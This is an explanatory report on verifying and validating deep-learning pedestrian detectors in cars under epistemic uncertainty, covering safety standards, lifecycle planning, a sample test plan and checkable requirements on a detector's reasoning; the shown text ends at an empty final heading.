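# Verification and validation of deep learning models under epistemic uncertainty in safety-critical systems

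## Verification, validation and epistemic uncertainty: the basic ideas

Engineers verify and validate a system before people rely on it. Verification means checking that a model or system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system are adequate for the intended use in the real environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) summarizes verification as checking whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system.

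Verification and validation of safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure or kill, have long depended on written requirements and on a design that people can read. A deep learning model, or deep neural network, is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. Engineers who put one in a car have to establish how it will behave without a readable design. They therefore face epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced by more data, more analysis or better models.

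### A pedestrian emergency brake

Pedestrian emergency braking, which many new cars have, is a convenient example. A camera films the road ahead, a neural network searches the images for people, and the car brakes automatically when it is about to hit one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open demonstrator of such a brake that runs only in a driving simulator. In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object ahead, and a program calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector network. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image is too unlike the training data, and a few rules reject implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. The car brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes these checks.

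SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions its engineers specify it for, is deliberately limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

A hazard is an event or state of the system that can lead to harm. Borg and colleagues found two. The first is a missed pedestrian, where the car fails to brake for somebody in its path. The severity is very high, but the driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. A detector that needs less evidence to report a pedestrian will miss fewer people but cause more ghost braking.

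Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs, in the wording of iTeh Standards, a catalogue of standards. A soft bumper protects pedestrians too, but it responds to no input and so falls outside functional safety. Three standards matter most for the brake:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems; the IEC reached the close of voting on its third edition in November 2026.
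- ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and covers hazards from malfunctions, as ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) sets out.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards from a functional insufficiency, a weakness in specification or performance that can cause a hazard although nothing has broken.

A missed pedestrian will often fall under ISO 21448, because the network can fail to detect the person even when the camera and computer work and the software runs as its programmers intended. The circumstance that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour, perhaps low sun or an unusual coat, is called a triggering condition.

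### Integrity levels and the V-model

A safety integrity level (SIL) sets how improbable a dangerous failure must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the function. IEC 61508 has four levels, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest, as itemis' *SIL (Safety Integrity Level)* explains. Analysts choose a level based on factors such as how severe the harm could be, how long people spend in danger and whether anyone could avert the harm. ISO 26262 has its own scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most stringent.

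Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, state the principle behind the automotive integrity levels: if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. An integrity level therefore sets requirements for how developers work, and meeting it does not centre on measuring an error rate. The principle depends on the standard prescribing methods that can expose faults in the kind of software being developed.

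In the V-model, engineers work down the left side of the V, turning broad safety goals into increasingly detailed requirements. They build the component at the bottom, then verify and validate up the right side, from single parts to the whole vehicle. SMIRK starts with one requirement, that the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This is refined into a requirement that the detector identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and then into numerical limits. For instance, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and must place each one within 50 centimetres of the true position.

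Engineers verify the first of those numbers by running the detector on images not used in training, counting the misses and comparing the result with 7%. Validation examines whether 7% is too many and whether the requirements leave anybody out. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so the system could pass every verification test and still not brake for a person who has fallen in the road. Under ISO 21448, as Borg and colleagues describe it, verification deals with hazardous scenarios that the engineers already know, while validation searches for unknown ones.

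The same gap appears in production cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars, uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers in its standard night test, and the 2023 Honda CR-V earned a rating of "advanced" in it. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which researchers changed the clothes and drove at an adult dummy at 25 mph. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, much as road workers do, neither the CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed at all, at any of three levels of street lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run of the study. Clothing was not the only factor, since the CR-V with low beams on an unlit road did not slow for plain black clothes either. The cause is unknown, so the failure cannot be attributed to a neural network in particular. But the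 CR-V's good rating with one set of clothes did not rule out complete failure when the dummy wore reflective strips.

Later tests by the motoring association AAA on four vehicles support the same conclusion. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, but high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and completely prevented detection in others.

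### What training leaves for an engineer to read

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that uses a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train a pedestrian detector, people first draw a box around every pedestrian in a collection of images. A training program runs an image through the network, compares the network's boxes with the ones people drew, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection, until the error stops falling. The result is a file of numbers, produced without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

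This procedure does not favour sound reasons for an answer over spurious cues, which are features that merely happen to accompany the right answer in the data. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on one such cue, snow in the background. Three standard software checks would all have missed this problem.

Requirements tracing links each requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it. An engineer can find the code that compares SMIRK's time to collision with four seconds, but cannot identify which weights detect children. Borg and colleagues use a table to trace requirements on the detector to requirements on the data, such as images of pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. The tracing stops at the data, so it gives no assurance that the network learned what the engineers wanted from those images.

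According to the National Academies, a set of training examples replaces the written specification for a learned component. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept training data as a substitute, because a specification covers inputs that nobody has yet seen, while a training set is bound to be incomplete and may not be representative. They also doubt that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising pedestrians, since people do it partly by rules and partly by examples.

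Code review works no better. The source code of a pedestrian detector shows how the network computes its output and how training adjusts the weights, but not how it recognises pedestrians, since the same code trained on pictures of cats would detect cats. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this is a real loss, because every reviewer is an expert on pedestrians and could spot bad logic in a readable classifier even without a specification. They judged which of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply to a component with a specification but no readable implementation. When they weighted the methods by how strongly the standard recommends each one, about three quarters of verification no longer applied, while 97% of testing still did. For a readable component with no specification, about half of each still applied. These figures depend on the two researchers'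 own judgement and do not measure how much each method reveals.

Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run, and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that several high-level safety standards use measures of this kind. The measure is informative for ordinary software because an untested branch may hide a fault. But in a typical neural network, every image passes through the same lines of code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs per network gave 100% code coverage for every network tested. On the same inputs, neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that at least one input activates, never rose above 34%, and it stayed at 1.5% or below for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

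Later work has cast doubt on neuron coverage, which had looked like a natural replacement. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments in which coverage measures for networks had no significant correlation with performance or with resistance to deliberately misleading inputs. It also raises a deeper objection that would apply even to a better measure: high coverage means that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned, which may happen simply because the test images share the biases of the training images. The score can be excellent even if neither set contains anyone wearing reflective strips.

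### Fog, and a person the data left out

Suppose the detector receives an image in which fog half hides a pedestrian, and the pixels do not show whether the grey shape is a person or a post. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or noise in the situation itself. Training on another ten thousand foggy images would not recover the detail hidden by the fog. A better sensor might, and a car can also slow down until it is close enough for a clearer view.

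Now suppose the sun is out and the camera has a sharp view of a child, but every pedestrian in the training data was an adult. The image contains everything needed to recognise a person, but the model has not been trained on children. The uncertainty is therefore epistemic, and training on images of children would reduce it. The SMIRK team, for example, trained on three adult figures and kept a child and a construction worker for verification. As a rough test for a whole model, the National Academies suggest checking whether accuracy still rises as engineers add training data. If it does, some of the error is epistemic.

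The two kinds of uncertainty mix in practice. If a detector's training images were all sunny, the foggy picture is also unfamiliar, and more data would reduce the uncertainty until only the part caused by the fog itself remained.

Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, and explain it with an imaginary universe of two planets. An astronomer who has recorded the planets' positions many times can estimate the probability of finding one of them in a given region. Under that model, the planet's current position is still a matter of chance, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The estimated probabilities also differ somewhat from the true ones, which is epistemic uncertainty, and more observations narrow the gap. Then the planets begin to move in a way the model cannot produce, because there is a third planet that nobody had thought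 of. This is ontological uncertainty, which Gansch and Adee describe as an unknown unknown, while they use "epistemic" for known unknowns. Earlier work treated both as epistemic, and they concede that the boundary is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is, and ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is the right model.

The separation matters in practice because a team that knows its data lack children can collect images of them, but a team that never thought of reflective strips won't know to look for them. Gansch and Adee think that safeguards built into the car can hardly help with such gaps, since they reflect only what the team knew, and put more weight on watching the system in use. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, agree that only an outside perspective, with different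 knowledge of the system and its surroundings, can resolve this kind of uncertainty.

### The model's uncertainty and the engineers' uncertainty

Researchers in this field use the word "epistemic" for two things that are easy to confuse. The first, predictive epistemic uncertainty, is the part of a model's uncertainty about a single output that comes from limited training data or doubt about which model to use. In a car's perception system, for example, it can change from one camera image to the next, and engineers can try to compute it while the car is moving.

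People have the other kind of uncertainty, which Burton and Herd call assurance uncertainty. They define it as a lack of knowledge, and so of confidence, about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. An assurance argument, or safety case, is a structured, reviewable argument that a safety claim holds, together with its evidence and assumptions. Engineers may doubt a test result, the reasoning that leads from the result to the claim, whether the claim was the right one to make, or whether it will still hold in five years.

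Different measures reduce the detector's uncertainty and assurance uncertainty. More images of children can lower the detector's uncertainty about a child. One of Burton and Herd's suggestions for reducing assurance uncertainty is to simplify the requirement, which involves no new images. Engineers cannot completely define a pedestrian, so they might have the system detect every obstacle, human or not. The assurance argument then no longer depends on that definition, although the system could do considerably more ghost braking.

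A detector gives each box a confidence score, which need not match the real chance that the detection is right, as Burton and Herd warn. Suppose it labels a road worker in reflective strips as a traffic sign, with a score of 0.99. The score is high even though the engineers have never tested such clothing and have no idea how often this error happens. An additional check for unfamiliar images may also miss the error because, as the National Academies explain, networks learn only the features that their training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from the old ones in some respect that never varied in the training data, its internal representation can look entirely familiar.

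Conversely, the same detector's output can be uncertain even when the engineers know a good deal about how it behaves in such cases. Suppose it gives a grey shape a score of 0.5 on a foggy morning. The engineers have measured its scores on thousands of representative foggy images and found that shapes with this score are people about half the time. They have also tested the car's response, which is to slow down.

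Reducing one kind of uncertainty can increase the other. If the team retrains the detector on road workers in reflective strips, its uncertainty about them should fall. But retraining changes the weights, so the old test results come from a network that is no longer in the car. Burton and Herd therefore want engineers to demonstrate, for every update, that improving one property has not unacceptably degraded another.

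## How verification and validation are planned across the safety lifecycle

The safety lifecycle is the sequence of activities, from hazard analysis to retirement, through which engineers make a system safe and show that it is safe. IEC 61508 divides it into sixteen numbered phases. Engineers analyse hazards in phase 3, plan the safety validation in phase 7 and carry it out in phase 13, so they decide how to judge the system before they build it.

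This order matters even more for a neural network than for ordinary software. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 8% of people in its test, and the limit is 7%. The team can retrain it overnight from a different random starting point and test again, and after enough attempts one version may well pass by luck. The team could also decide, after seeing the results, that the hardest images were unrealistic and drop them. A plan that fixes the images, the limit and the response to failure in advance makes it much harder to do either without anyone noticing.

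### Adding training to the V-model

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to fit deep learning into this lifecycle. According to BSC, the Barcelona supercomputing centre that took part, the two conflict because safety engineering needs deterministic software that clearly passes or fails its tests, while deep learning depends on data and has an element of chance. AI development "crashes head-on with traditional safety development processes", according to the announcement of a project webinar, HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*.

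The project had case studies in three industries. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) mentions assisted braking for cars and, for trains, detecting anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics. AIKO, one of the partner companies, led the third study, on spacecraft. The partners published *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which describes how the intended function works in particular situations for each industry.

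The project's lifecycle is called AI-FSM, where FSM stands for functional safety management, the systematic steps a company follows to develop a safety-critical system. *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex to these steps, so a team uses it alongside its existing procedures and keeps the V-model. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the European Commission's summary of the project up to March 2024, the lifecycle covers setting up training and validation data, training the model, and running it in operation (inference). The summary also reports that "relevant entities" assessed the lifecycle positively, but does not identify them or their criteria.

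ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, describes the individual checks in each phase in more detail. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report recommends starting from a traditional safety lifecycle and adapting it to AI, including repeated rounds of training.

Machine-learning engineers use the word "validation" in a different sense from such a plan. They mean a check during training on whether the model has converged, typically using a set of images called the validation set. According to TR 5469, this check is a precondition for testing and does not guarantee the quality of the final product. A good score on the validation set is therefore weak evidence that the brake is adequate for real roads.

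The team also has to decide which networks the plan covers. Carmakers have traditionally left components out of rigorous safety evaluation if the hazard analysis gave them no integrity level. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, argue that such components can still contribute to hazards when they contain AI. For example, a network that brightens the camera image before the detector receives it is not a braking function, but it could blur a pedestrian into the background.

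### Preparing the data

The data phase starts from the hazard analysis and the operational design domain. Gaps in the training images can become gaps in the detector. In the blunt wording of TR 5469, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." It gives four criteria, which would apply to the pedestrian detector as follows:

- Every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis has corresponding data. If the list includes a child crossing from the left, the team can point to images of one.
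- The test images cover all reasonable variations of each dangerous situation, such as different clothing and distances.
- Each situation has enough test images, and they are diverse enough. A thousand frames from one video of one child would not do.
- The detector's results are stable across images that a person would regard as the same case. A detection should not vanish because the child is two pixels further left. The team can check this only after training.

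Nobody can photograph every combination of circumstances, so TR 5469 includes combinatorial coverage, a method from ordinary software testing. Suppose the team describes each image by one of four distances, four kinds of clothing, three figures and three positions of the sun. There are 144 combinations, but sixteen well-chosen ones can cover every pair of values, such as reflective strips with low sun. TR 5469 associates this pair-wise coverage with medium safety requirements and suggests that stricter requirements may call for covering every set of three values, which here takes at least 48 combinations.

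Pair-wise coverage could miss a failure that occurs only when a child wears reflective strips in low sun. It also does not cover circumstances that the team never listed.

Labels made by people need checking too, because the training program treats every label as correct. In an example in TR 5469, two people independently annotate each image, and a third annotates a random 10%. Their disagreements give an idea of how reliable the labels are. The team also writes a labelling policy that specifies, for example, how to mark a pedestrian half hidden by a tree. This policy and the data specification are the main documents from the data phase. The data specification sets the number and type of images and how the team divides them between training and testing.

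If a required combination is missing, the team collects more images or produces them in a simulator. It may also remove some common images to restore the balance. If the team cannot get enough data, TR 5469 permits it to loosen its coverage rule, provided it records what it will check individually in tests of the whole system. This is sensible for very rare situations, but a team under time pressure could use it to avoid collecting data it could get, so someone outside the data team should have to approve the change.

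### Training the model

Training begins with the approved data and a choice of network. Even good data do not guarantee that the network learns the intended behaviour, so the team looks for signs that it has merely fitted the training images. In cross-validation, for example, engineers train the model several times, leaving out a different part of the images each time, and measure performance on the part left out. TR 5469 also suggests comparing networks of different sizes and choosing a smaller one if it meets the other objectives, because large models can be too sensitive to small changes in the input.

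In a process failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list how each step of training could fail, what would follow and how to prevent it. For example, copies of test images might get into the training set and make the later test far too easy. The training phase produces the trained weights, this analysis, and a record of the data and settings that lets another engineer reconstruct the training.

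When the results fall short, engineers often need more or better data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) divides the lifecycle into four stages, the first three of which are data management, model learning and model verification. If training does not produce a good enough model, engineers return to data management to collect, augment and analyse more data.

Such a return has wider effects than a correction to ordinary software. Engineers usually design the safety measures in ordinary software not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. TR 5469 explains that this does not work for a trained network, because images that the team adds to deal with one danger can also change how the network handles another. If the team adds images of children, for example, it has to test the detector on adults again.

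Explanation methods, which aim to show what influenced a model's output, can be useful at several points in the lifecycle. SAFEXPLAIN builds them in from the start, an approach HiPEAC calls "explainability by design". *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review by researchers at Lund University, examines their use in data handling, model development and deployment. During training, a map of the image regions that contributed to a detection might reveal that the network relies on the roadside instead of the person. The same kind of evidence can help engineers find out what the images lack in the data phase, and can help investigators after an accident if the car recorded the camera's input.

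TR 5469 cautions that understanding a network's middle layers through these methods does not by itself justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation. The plan therefore needs separate evidence that the explanations are faithful. It also needs requirements for the network's reasoning, which the team writes before looking at any explanations.

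### Running the model in the car

The network that controls a car's brakes often differs slightly from the one the team trained. To make it run fast enough on the car's computer, engineers may store its weights with fewer digits or remove the less important weights. Both steps can change the output, so a detection that barely passed the threshold on the development computer may fall below it in the car.

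EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls its approach learning assurance. Its guidance includes process planning, management of requirements and architecture, and data management. EASA draws the lifecycle as a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. In the second, they convert the model for the aircraft's computer and verify the converted model there. A car team following the same approach would repeat its tests on the car's own computer.

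This check includes timing, because an accurate detection can still come too late. At 70 km/h, a car travels almost two metres in a tenth of a second. According to CORDIS, SAFEXPLAIN, whose case studies run on NVIDIA's Orin computer, therefore worked on guaranteeing how long the AI software takes to run.

The project also developed checks on whether a prediction deserves trust while the system is running. The same CORDIS summary describes three different problems that they should detect:

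- The input differs from the training data. A dog, for example, appears in front of a system that learned only about people.
- The input resembles the training data, but the model still cannot make a trustworthy prediction about it.
- The input does not contain enough information, as when two objects overlap in the image.

The dog and the weak model mainly involve predictive epistemic uncertainty, while overlapping objects largely involve aleatoric uncertainty. The team therefore goes back to the data to address the dog, but looks at the choice of sensor or speed to address a person who is almost completely hidden behind another. Lowe, Ulan and colleagues' *Managing Sources of Uncertainty in Utilizing AI in Development and Deployment* (2025) is a SAFEXPLAIN paper on this subject.

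### What the standards require and leave open

The most important document for carmakers is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so the document sets out principles for an assurance argument that each project writes. It covers data, verification and validation, safety analysis and measures during operation, and leaves hazard analysis to the existing vehicle standards.

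Work under ISO/PAS 8800 is iterative. Engineers use a causal model, a description of how weaknesses in an AI system arise, to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce the risk. Suppose a test shows that a detector misses many pedestrians in low sun. The engineers suspect that the training set has too few such images, so they add some, retrain and test again. If the miss rate falls, they have reduced an epistemic uncertainty. If it stays the same, the suspected cause was probably wrong, and they might next examine whether the sun blinds the camera. The developer still has to decide which causes to consider, which measures to try and how low the miss rate must be.

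TR 5469 applies to all industries and is guidance, without binding requirements. It classifies each use of AI along two lines. The usage level describes the AI's role, from A1, where it can make automated decisions in a safety-relevant system, to D, where it cannot affect the safety function at all. The technology class describes how well existing methods apply:

- For Class I, the existing safety standards are enough.
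- For Class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

TR 5469 includes an example similar to the pedestrian brake, in which a car uses a neural network to interpret camera images. The example is classified as level A1 and Class II. It is in Class II because suitable methods are available, for instance for specifying the data and the labels. But the team still has to show that these methods reduce the risk enough, so the classification is better read as a working assumption than as evidence of safety.

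AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is narrower and more prescriptive about the safety argument. It guides a team through six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the team produces evidence and fits it into a prepared argument pattern. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK. The method does not set numerical limits such as SMIRK's 7%, so a team could complete every stage with a limit that is far too lenient.

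These documents also differ in status. ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification whose first edition was published in December 2024. In August 2026 the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under the specification, for the research and development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. The certificate covers the centre's management processes, so it does not show that any particular detector works.

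TR 5469, published in January 2024, is still listed as current in the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will replace it. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, according to BSI, the British standards body. The main change is that Part 1 will contain requirements, as its title in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, indicates. The committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was open for comment until 11 April 2026.

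A company may have to follow several of these documents at once. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS (2025) combined ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 into one lifecycle and illustrated it with an AI-based motor controller. Suppliers may also have to satisfy Automotive SPICE, a model for assessing how well they develop software. Version 4.0 of the model includes processes for machine learning.

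*Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025) compares these processes with AI-FSM, using SAFEXPLAIN's railway demonstrator. It found the two lifecycles strongly compatible, with some warnings and limitations. But matching the main processes was not enough to establish full alignment, and the paper calls for a deeper comparison of individual practices and the contents of the resulting documents. A supplier therefore cannot assume that its Automotive SPICE documents will satisfy AI-FSM, even where the phases have similar names.

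### A plan for the pedestrian detector

The following plan is for a brake like SMIRK's in a real car. The limits of 7% and 50 centimetres come from SMIRK, and the labelling rule is the example from TR 5469. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Activity | Gap in knowledge | Evidence | Pass criterion, fixed in advance | Independent check | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Which people and conditions could lead to harm? | List of scenarios for each hazard | Every scenario has a data requirement and a test | Safety assessor from another department | Extend the list or narrow the operational design domain |
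| Data check | Do the images cover the scenarios? Are the labels right? | Counts for each combination; labelling records | Every pair of listed values present; annotators disagree on fewer than 1% of pedestrians | Data specialist who did not collect the images | Collect or relabel images |
| Training review | Does the result depend on luck? | Results of five training runs | All five runs meet the limits on the development images | Engineer from another project | Change the training or return to the data |
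| Test of the trained model | How often does it miss people? | 1,000 unseen pedestrians within 50 m | At most 56 misses; every position error within 50 cm | Test team that alone has access to the images | Analyse the causes, retrain, use new test images |
| Check of reasons | Does it rely on spurious cues? | Explanations that have passed a faithfulness test | The written requirements on reasoning are met | Reviewers who did not train the model | Correct the data and retrain |
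| Test on the car's computer | Did conversion change the model? | The same test on the converted model | Same limits; every result within 0.1 seconds | Integration team | Repeat the conversion |
| Simulator and test track | Does the car brake when it should? Are the requirements adequate? | Runs with children, reflective strips and people on the ground | No collision in any listed scenario; no ghost braking in 1,000 runs without a pedestrian | External test organisation | Revise the requirements or restrict the function |
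| Field monitoring | What did the team not think of? | Accident reports and recorded images | No missed pedestrian or ghost braking with an unknown cause | Safety manager outside the development team | Restrict the function and analyse the impact |

The limit is 56 misses rather than 70, which is 7% of 1,000, because a detector whose true miss rate is just over 7% would have close to an even chance of passing with a limit of 70. With a limit of 56, its chance is under 5%, provided that the test images are representative and independent. Even a detector that truly misses only 6% of pedestrians would pass just a third of the time or so, so the team needs a larger test or a better detector to be reasonably sure of passing. TR 5469 recommends choosing the size of such tests from the target failure rate and the desired confidence.

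The test team keeps the images to itself because a test is much less informative once the developers know what is in it. If they study the 80 pedestrians that a failed detector missed and retrain it with those people in mind, the next score on the same images will be too optimistic. The team therefore needs new images after a failed test, and the plan needs to provide for them. The plan should also state when testing will stop. In a warehouse robot example, TR 5469 lists stopping criteria, which the team sets in advance, as a condition for deciding that verification is complete.

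Most of the activities reduce assurance uncertainty without changing the detector. Retraining with more images after a failure can reduce the detector's own uncertainty, but the team has to test the detector again to know whether it did.

The track tests are the main opportunity for validation. SMIRK's requirements do not cover a person lying on the ground. If the car does not brake for one, the developers should revise the requirements and return to the step at the top of the table.

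### Field data and model updates

Once cars are on the road, conditions can come to differ from those in the training data. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, perhaps because of the season or a new sensor, from concept drift, in which the relationship between input and correct output changes. For concept drift, TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges whether a worker is standing far enough from a machine. If the machine becomes faster, a distance that used to be safe no longer is, although the sensor still measures the same thing.

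The team should plan for such changes during development. TR 5469 suggests a model change protocol, which lists foreseeable reasons for a change, such as planned updates or anomalies in the field, and the action to take for each. It also adopts a sequence from IEC 61508 in which engineers analyse the impact of the change, verify the changed part and the parts it affects, and, depending on the impact, revalidate the whole system. They also run regression tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working.

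What the pedestrian team has to repeat depends on what has changed:

- **New weights.** Suppose field reports show that the car does not brake for road workers in reflective strips. The team adds this clothing to the hazard analysis, collects images and retrains. The old labels remain usable, but the team has to repeat every activity in the table from the training review to the test track, since any detection may have changed. It should also keep some of the new images out of training, or it will have nothing with which to test the correction.
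- **A new camera with the same weights.** The network is identical, but its inputs are not. The team has to check whether the old images still represent what the camera produces, and repeat the tests with images from the new one.
- **A higher speed limit with the same network and camera.** At 70 km/h, SMIRK's four-second threshold means recognising a stationary person up to about 78 metres away, and at 110 km/h about 122 metres. SMIRK's data requirements end at 100 metres, so the team has to return to the data although nothing in the detector has changed.

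A regression test also has to examine more than the total number of misses. Suppose the old detector missed 3 of 100 children and 47 of 900 adults, while the updated one misses 12 children and 33 adults. The total falls from 50 to 45, within the limit of 56, but the detector now misses four times as many children. Burton and Herd want engineers to rule out this kind of degradation for every update. To detect it, the plan needs separate limits for important groups and enough images of each for a meaningful result.

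These rules assume that the network changes only in discrete updates. TR 5469 allows a model to keep learning during operation only at usage level D, where it has no influence on the safety function. A braking network that adjusted its weights during driving would no longer be the tested version after the first adjustment, so it falls outside the scheme.

ISO/PAS 8800 also provides for collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and revalidating and reapproving a retrained model before it returns to the road. This can be expensive for a manufacturer that wants to update its detector every month. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), which deals with driverless trains, lists two related open problems: how to adapt a safety case automatically when the data or the operational design domain change, and how assessors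 could reuse earlier results for a changed system. Reuse is hard to justify for a retrained network because engineers cannot yet tell from the changed weights which old results still hold.

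## Turning "understandable reasoning" into requirements that can be checked

The plan for the pedestrian detector includes checking its reasoning against written requirements. Somebody has to write those requirements first, and engineers have trouble specifying even the basic task of detecting pedestrians.

### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend and what they specify. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, trace it to three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable; the system, including its interactions with people and other machines, is also complex and unpredictable; and decisions pass from a person to a system that does not understand their context as the person does. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, without needing a written rule.

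The requirement "detect pedestrians" is hard to define precisely. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the Merriam-Webster definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which taken literally excludes anyone in a wheelchair. The white paper suggests "person" instead, which is closer to the intention but also includes the driver of an oncoming car. If the team then excludes people in vehicles, it has to decide whether a motorist climbing out of one counts.

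Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest that a recognition task such as detecting pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable". Engineers can still state the top-level requirement, trace it to the hazards and specify the training data carefully. For the recognition itself, Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications. For example, engineers can use the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall to filter out false detections, or they can build the rule into the training or check it on the finished model.

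*Scenario-based safety assessment of AI-enhanced automated driving systems* (2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses "semantic gap" differently, to mean the missing connection between symbolic concepts, such as "pedestrian", and the pixels in a camera image. An adult in a dark coat fits the same description at noon and at dusk, but the pixel values are very different. Even a perfect definition of a pedestrian would therefore not let engineers work out from the pixels whether an image contains one.

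Practitioners encounter both problems. One person interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) had high-level measures of safety and comfort, but thought it was hard to specify every function of the driving software precisely. Another described colleagues who set requirements on sensors, data, calibration and annotation, which should then "somehow" influence the model's accuracy. That person warned that small deviations in these can completely degrade the system.

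### Four requirements on the detector's reasoning

A partial specification can also cover how the detector reaches its output. "Structured, understandable reasoning" is too vague to test, but engineers can divide it into four narrower requirements. These requirements overlap, and the division is a way to organise them. The numbers below are illustrative.

**Outputs depend on relevant features.** The detector should report a pedestrian because of the person's body. Engineers can test this by replacing the person in an image with background, which should make the detection disappear. If they replace the bus stop beside the person instead, the detection should remain. The detector would violate this requirement if it reported a pedestrian at an empty bus stop because most bus stops in the training images had people at them. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed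 to an output, can help find such cases.

**Outputs do not change with irrelevant context.** The detector violates this requirement if it finds a woman in front of a hedge but misses her when the engineers replace the hedge with an equally bright wall, because the wall is no reason to doubt that she is there. The team has to decide beforehand which context is irrelevant. For example, a bus behind a figure is relevant if the figure is part of an advertisement on the bus. The requirement also needs a tolerance, because some backgrounds make a person harder to see, such as a dark hedge behind a dark coat. It might allow the confidence score to fall by 0.1, provided the detection never disappears within 50 metres.

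**Inner concepts are consistent with known relations.** A head belongs to a person, so if the network's inner layers indicate a head at some point in the image but the detector reports no person there, one of them is wrong. The rule doesn't work in reverse, because a person's head may be hidden behind a branch. It also has exceptions, such as a face on a poster. Engineers can write such relations as logical rules, but they first need evidence that the network represents heads at all.

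**Similar cases are treated alike.** An adult and a child who are equally visible at the same distance should both be detected. The requirement could state that the miss rates for the two groups may differ by at most one percentage point. A detector that missed 3% of adults and 9% of children would violate it. A detector also treats similar cases differently if it detects a man in one frame and misses him in the next, although he has barely moved. Burton and McDermid classify differing behaviour under similar inputs as technical uncertainty, a lack of predictability in the components. "Similar" is hard to define, because two images can differ by only a few pixels even when one shows a person and the other a post.

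Engineers still need limits on misses and ghost braking, because a detector that never reported anybody would be unaffected by the background and would treat adults and children alike. The requirements on reasoning mainly reduce assurance uncertainty. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in a test and depends on their bodies to find the rest, engineers have better grounds to expect a similar miss rate on a road without bus stops.

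### Where the test cases come from

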